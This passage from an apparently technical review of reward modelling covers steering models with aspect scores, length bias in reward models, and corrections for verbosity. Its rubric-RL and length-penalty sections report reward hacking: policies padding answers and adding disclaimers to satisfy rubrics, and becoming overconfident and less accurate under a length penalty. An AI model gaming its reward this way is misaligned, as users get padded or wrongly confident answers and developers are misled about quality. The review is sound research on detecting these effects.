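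With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the answer "No" to the question about the Rudimental song has a helpfulness of 1 and a verbosity of 0, while the full-sentence answer has 0.75 and 0.5. If a user asks for a helpfulness of 1 and a verbosity of 0.5, "No" is 0.5 from the target and the full sentence is 0.25 from it, so the program picks the full sentence. If the user lowers the verbosity target to 0, the program picks "No" because it matches the target exactly.

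Adams and colleagues tested this on 500 HelpSteer2 prompts, using the human ratings to decide which response was closer to the target. For comparison, they described the target in words and had the language model pick a response directly. Random choice would be right half the time.

| Language model | Picks a response directly | Scores each aspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
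| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Removing the examples with human scores lowered accuracy only slightly in a separate test with two smaller models, from 55.2% to 54.4% in one and from 56.0% to 55.3% in the other. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from scoring the aspects separately and using a formula to make the final choice. This takes one call to the model per aspect, but a developer can store the scores and reuse them for any target.

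The method only chooses between finished responses. If both are long, a user who asks for brevity still gets a long answer. To control new text, a developer would have to generate many candidates or use the scores to train a policy. Even with the 70B model, nearly a third of the choices were wrong.

### Missed targets and side effects

A request for a shorter answer can fail because the answer is still too long or because it also becomes less accurate. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure these failures separately. They treat each text as a point whose coordinates are its scores on several qualities. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the user's target and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance between target and result:

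$$\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

They split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of the change the model actually made.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.3 for formality, and the user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. It missed the target by 0.1 on difficulty and 0.3 on formality:

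- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32.
- Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- The model moved the text by √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71.

Chang and colleagues used four qualities that a program can calculate: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Calculating them by program avoids confusing a model's mistakes with a rater's. They took 64 texts from sources such as news articles and novels, and asked for 32 different rewrites of each. For example, they might request a version that is slightly longer, much more formal and easier to read.

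The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for random results. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Some of the remaining miscalibration may be due to the wording of the requests, because a word like "slightly" doesn't specify an exact amount. Side effects improved much less, and even Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718.

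Many side effects followed patterns common in ordinary writing. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to change in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted opposite directions. The two don't have to change together, because the difficulty formula depends on the length of words and sentences, while the formality formula depends on the mix of parts of speech.

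Changing the prompt did little to prevent side effects, even when the new prompt explained how to change each quality or included an instruction to leave everything else alone. More detailed prompts did reduce Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration from 0.667 to as low as 0.444.

Picking the best of several attempts worked better. With four attempts per request, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. The small model could therefore write suitable texts but rarely did so on the first try. Beyond four attempts, each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

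Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. They simplified the task to two qualities, difficulty and formality, and asked for a change in only one of them. These are the average results on new texts:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
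| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training made the model much better at reaching the target but didn't reduce side effects. The starting model's low side-effect score is somewhat misleading, because the model returned the original text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests, which avoids side effects but doesn't fulfil the request. The trained model stopped doing this.

The training also nearly closed the gap in side effects between requests that change difficulty and formality in the same direction and those that change them in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to control the two qualities more independently. But the gap closed mostly because side effects got worse for the same-direction requests, which had been easier. Their average side-effect score rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite-direction requests fell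 only from 0.330 to 0.317.

Formulas supplied the aspect scores in this experiment, so it needed no human ratings or comparisons. A developer would still need people or a model to score qualities such as correctness or humour. Comparisons would be a poor substitute for scores here, because a developer could know which of two rewrites is better without knowing how far either is from the target.

### How far plain instructions go

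Users in that experiment made their requests in ordinary language, and the scores appeared only in training. In SteerLM, the user also has to write the scores. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare these two kinds of request in *Steerable by Design*. They fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on conversations that each expressed a particular concept. One version received the concept as a plain instruction, and the other as a SteerLM-style list of features and levels.

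A language model judged how clearly each of 100 concepts appeared in the responses, and by this measure the version with plain instructions steered more strongly. It also did better than a Pythia model that received instructions without this extra training, so plain instructions worked well for a model this weak only after it was trained to follow them.

Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours plain instructions. The features in the lists came from an automatic analysis of another model's internal activity, so a user could name a concept in words but had to describe it indirectly with a list. A setting like "verbosity: 1" would be much easier for people to interpret. The test also measured whether a concept appeared, not whether a model could reach a level between two extremes.

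A separate numerical control for common requests such as "keep it short" seems hard to justify in a model that already follows instructions well. Numbers are still useful when the exact amount matters, or when software has to apply the same setting to thousands of prompts.

It is less clear how well current models handle unusual combinations, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. The newest models that Chang and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from the first half of 2025. Current models probably come closer to the requested amount of change, because the larger and newer models in the study did. Their side effects are harder to predict, since these barely decreased across the same models. Chang and colleagues have released their test, and nearly all of the scoring uses formulas, so repeating it with a current model would be inexpensive.

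## Effects on length bias

Most prompts don't mention length, so the length of a policy's answers depends largely on what its reward favours. Early reward models often gave longer answers higher scores. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 responses and their scores from a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's overall comparisons.

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a reward model is biased, because longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and one answer explains in 40 words how to cool the skin. A second answer takes 120 words and adds what to avoid and when to see a doctor, so it deserves a higher score. A third also takes 120 words but only explains the cooling three times. Scoring the third answer above the first is length bias, but word count alone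 can't distinguish this from correctly scoring the second above the first.

### Whether separate ratings keep length out of the labels

Wang and colleagues had raters score verbosity in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 partly to keep reward models from scoring responses higher just for being longer. Verbosity was almost unrelated to helpfulness in HelpSteer2, but most of ArmoRM's aspect scores correlated strongly with verbosity. Separate scoring therefore doesn't guarantee that each score is unaffected by length.

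Most of the available evidence is indirect. A direct test would need both aspect ratings and overall choices for the same responses. Researchers would then train a reward model on each kind of label, train the same policy against each reward model, and compare the lengths of equally good answers.

In their study of essay scoring, Kucia and colleagues calculated how strongly scores correlated with word counts, for human raters and for Llama 3.1 70B:

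| Dataset | What raters scored | Human raters | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The human scores are consistent with the case for aspect ratings. Based on the squared correlations, length shares about 50% of its variance with the overall scores, 14% with the DREsS scores and 3% with the ELLIPSE scores.

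But the two datasets differ in their essays as well as their scoring. ASAP 2.0 consists of persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, and a short one may well leave out much of the argument. The ELLIPSE essays are by people learning English, and five of the six traits scored concern language, such as grammar and vocabulary, which writing more doesn't improve. Raters might have produced a similar gap even if they had given every essay a single score.

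In overall scoring, the model's scores correlated less with length than people's scores did. Kucia and colleagues think the model followed the content criteria more closely than people did. Less consistent scoring by the model could also explain the difference, because random error weakens a score's correlation with everything, including length.

Comparisons can also depend heavily on length. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers chose the weaker document more than half the time when it was the longer one.

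### Length after training

A single aspect can affect the length of a policy's answers. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model in their Fine-Grained RLHF experiments, the answers became 76% longer.

The two remaining reward models, for facts and completeness, don't penalise a true sentence that the reader doesn't need. Aspect ratings therefore limit length only if at least one aspect counts against unnecessary text. The experiment can't show whether aspect ratings lead to less length bias than overall preferences, because both versions of the policy learned from aspect scores.

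Wang and colleagues' best policy in HelpSteer2-Preference also wrote longer answers than its starting model, averaging 2,200 characters after REINFORCE training, up 27% from 1,729. This increase is weak evidence about the effect of label format, because the reward model was trained on both helpfulness ratings and overall choices. To isolate that effect, the team would have had to train a separate reward model on each kind of label and do a matching REINFORCE run with each.

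The extra length is not necessarily a bias. The policy also did much better on AlpacaEval with scores adjusted for length, so its answers were probably better in other ways too.

### Rubrics that reward longer answers

A rubric can reward length without mentioning it. If every criterion requires a response to contain some fact or warning, each added sentence is another chance to meet one and usually doesn't lower the score.

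Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of content, such as a stated fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench's rubrics, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

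They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, with a fairly accurate model as the judge. Mean response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the criteria against errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

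Three frontier models then compared the trained policy with the starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

The drop in factual correctness may be partly due to length. The instructions told the judges to count false claims, so an answer with 4 errors in 40 claims should score worse than one with 1 error in 10, even though the error rate is the same. During training, answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but their error rate was hardly related to how many criteria they met. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each training setup only once.

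*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards using the same base model, the same collection of medical rubrics and the same judge during training. Coverage is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred a policy's response to the starting model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Win rate | Mean length (characters) |
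|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The training runs limited responses to 2,000 tokens, or very roughly 9,000 characters of English, and many responses under the coverage reward probably reached that limit. In one example about a cough, the policy finished its answer, signed off and then started again several times. Mahmoud and colleagues saw much less growth in length with the same base model and rubric collection, so the judge and the training settings probably matter a good deal.

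The overall preference reward led to much shorter answers, but the experiment doesn't cleanly compare overall judgments with rubrics. The judge read the rubric and scored both responses on coverage, correctness and necessity before choosing between them. It was also instructed to mark down padding.

However, instructions against padding do not always shorten responses. The two general criteria in the third row required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct, yet responses were nearly as long as without them. One reason may be that a yes-or-no criterion gives no partial credit. A response with thirty unnecessary sentences fails, and so does one with ten, so the policy gains nothing by cutting twenty.

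Ryu and colleagues' own reward, called FORK, makes each unnecessary sentence costly. For every criterion the response meets, a judge finds the sentences that help to meet it, and those sentences share one point of credit equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with coverage $C$:

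$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

β sets how much coverage counts relative to precision, and a value of 1 weights them equally. Suppose a response has ten sentences, of which five are necessary and correct, and a coverage of 0.70. With β = 1, its reward is 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 / 1.2, or about 0.58. If the policy adds ten more sentences and only one is necessary and correct, precision falls to 0.30. Even if coverage rises to 0.75, the reward drops to about 0.43, whereas a reward for coverage alone would increase.

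FORK still relies on separate judgments, but it kept most of the gain in coverage with answers about as short as those from the overall preference reward. The growth in length therefore seems to come from rubrics that mostly reward more content, not from using separate criteria.

The win rates need more caution, because the judge's instructions listed conciseness among five qualities to score. Ryu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with instructions from another study. A policy whose answers averaged 6,748 characters beat the starting model 20.7% of the time under the first instructions and 88.6% of the time under the second. Whether the judge treats a long answer as a bad one therefore depends a lot on its instructions.

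In an exam setting, rubrics did not favour longer answers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Both models then graded all the answers. Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's but scored almost the same on average (0.875 against 0.868). Luna's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while its answers stayed about the same length.

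Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 across judges. Lin attributes this to completeness, because an answer that meets more criteria is usually both longer and better. But in this experiment, length is tied to the model that wrote the answer. If Sonnet 5's answers were somewhat worse in content, the judges' preference for length could have made up the difference. The experiment had no human graders to check this.

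These results are compatible with the growth in length during training. Lin's rubrics have at most four criteria, and most of the questions have an official answer, so extra text can do little to raise the score of a complete response. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified have about 26 criteria per prompt. Lin also graded answers from models that had not trained against the rubrics, whereas a policy in training has thousands of chances to learn that adding content raises its score.

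### Subtracting verbosity from a score

If a developer has verbosity scores, they can use them to correct other scores for length. Let $r$ be the score to correct and $v$ the verbosity score. The corrected score is

$$r' = r - \lambda v$$

The developer chooses λ so that $r'$ has no linear relationship with verbosity:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r',v) = \mathrm{Cov}(r,v) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(v) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

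Suppose $r$ has a standard deviation of 1, $v$ has a standard deviation of 0.8, and their correlation is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the variance of $v$ is 0.64, so λ is 0.4 / 0.64 = 0.625. A response that is two points more verbose than the other must therefore lead by more than 1.25 points in the original score to be preferred.

This calculation treats the whole correlation as bias. If half of it arises because wordier answers contain more useful information, the right coefficient is about 0.31, and using 0.625 penalises useful detail. The two scores alone aren't enough to determine which coefficient is right.

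Scores for other qualities can help. Lamparth and colleagues give a version of the correction for several features, which works like a multiple regression and estimates the effect of verbosity with the other features held constant. Take verbosity, completeness and the reward, all scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose verbosity and completeness correlate at 0.6, and the reward correlates at 0.5 with verbosity and 0.7 with completeness. The simple correction would use a coefficient of 0.5. With completeness included, the coefficient for verbosity is

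$$\frac{0.5 - 0.6\times 0.7}{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.125$$

Most of the apparent reward for length in this example was a reward for completeness. A developer can distinguish the two only with a completeness score, which is a good reason to collect ratings for more than one aspect.

ArmoRM corrects each aspect score for verbosity separately, before its gate combines them. If every corrected score has zero covariance with verbosity, so does any fixed weighted average of them. But ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, which can reintroduce covariance. For example, a corrected score might have a covariance with verbosity of 0.2 on medical prompts and −0.2 on maths prompts, which averages to zero with equal numbers of each. If the gate weights that score 0.9 on medical prompts and 0.1 on maths prompts, the average becomes (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.08, and wordier medical answers still tend to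 score higher.

Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem when they tested another team's length correction on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now penalised length. In three of them, this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction.

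A linear correction for length may also be inaccurate, because going from 50 to 150 words often adds substance, whereas going from 1,050 to 1,150 seldom does. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that earlier methods typically assumed a linear relationship between length and reward or did not specify its form. It instead uses a small model to learn the curve. When the researchers used the corrected rewards to pick chosen and rejected responses for direct preference optimisation, the two groups differed less in length than with other methods.

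### Corrections that go too far

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bu and colleagues (2025) observed that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and produce worse results.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on maths problems, where an answer can get longer and stay correct. For each problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B write three answers:

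- a correct one, about 171 words long on average
- an incorrect one, about 184 words long
- a wordier version of the correct one, about 477 words long

A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often whether that answer is short or long. An older model based on DeBERTa usually picked the correct answer when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity.

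Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of bias by changing the reward model's internal representation of a response, $h$. They averaged the representations of the wordy correct answers and of the concise ones, and scaled the difference between the averages to a length of 1. This gave a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity, which they removed from every response before the model scored it:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

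This did not reduce accuracy on concise answers. The method doesn't depend on aspect ratings because it uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in length, which a developer can generate.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

Even if a correction makes answers shorter without penalising useful detail, the policy may start to exploit another flaw in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong reward model with a penalty for length:

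$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 changed the averages as follows:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Response length** | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| **Stated confidence, from 0 to 1** | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| **Chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one** | 72% | 65% |
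| **Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions** | 56% | 41% |

The policy became more confident while getting many more open-ended questions wrong. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who ran only a multiple-choice test would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

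A likely explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words. A length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", and many reward models already give them lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one.

Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning the model needed, so the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed penalties instead of estimating λ from the relationship between reward and length, so a milder correction might have reduced accuracy less.

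A length penalty could also encourage flattery. In a separate analysis, the team studied 14,375 model responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The correction's effect also depends on the reference model, whose responses may not resemble those in the test.

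A simplified case shows why. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution. Let $L$ be length and $C$ be stated confidence, and let $w_L$ be the weight that the reward originally gives to length. If a developer removes that weight, the formula for the best policy under RLHF implies that average confidence changes by

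$$\Delta_C = -\frac{w_L}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(L, C)$$

With $w_L$ = 0.5 and β = 1, if the reference model's longer responses tend to express more doubt, the covariance between length and confidence might be −0.4, and the correction would raise average confidence by 0.2. If another reference model's confidence is unrelated to length, the correction leaves its average confidence unchanged. Both developers would see the same score on the fixed test, because they use the same test responses and reward model.

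To detect substitution, developers have to compare responses from policies trained with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two reference models and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. A short training run is enough, or developers can use the reward model to select the best of several responses. None of the 30 published bias corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to rule out substitution. Five, including the one by Bu and colleagues, showed a drop in true quality in at least one setting.

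Aspect ratings make these checks easier, but only for the qualities being rated. HelpSteer2's correctness score could have revealed the fall in accuracy in the length-penalty experiment, but none of the dataset's five aspects measures confidence.
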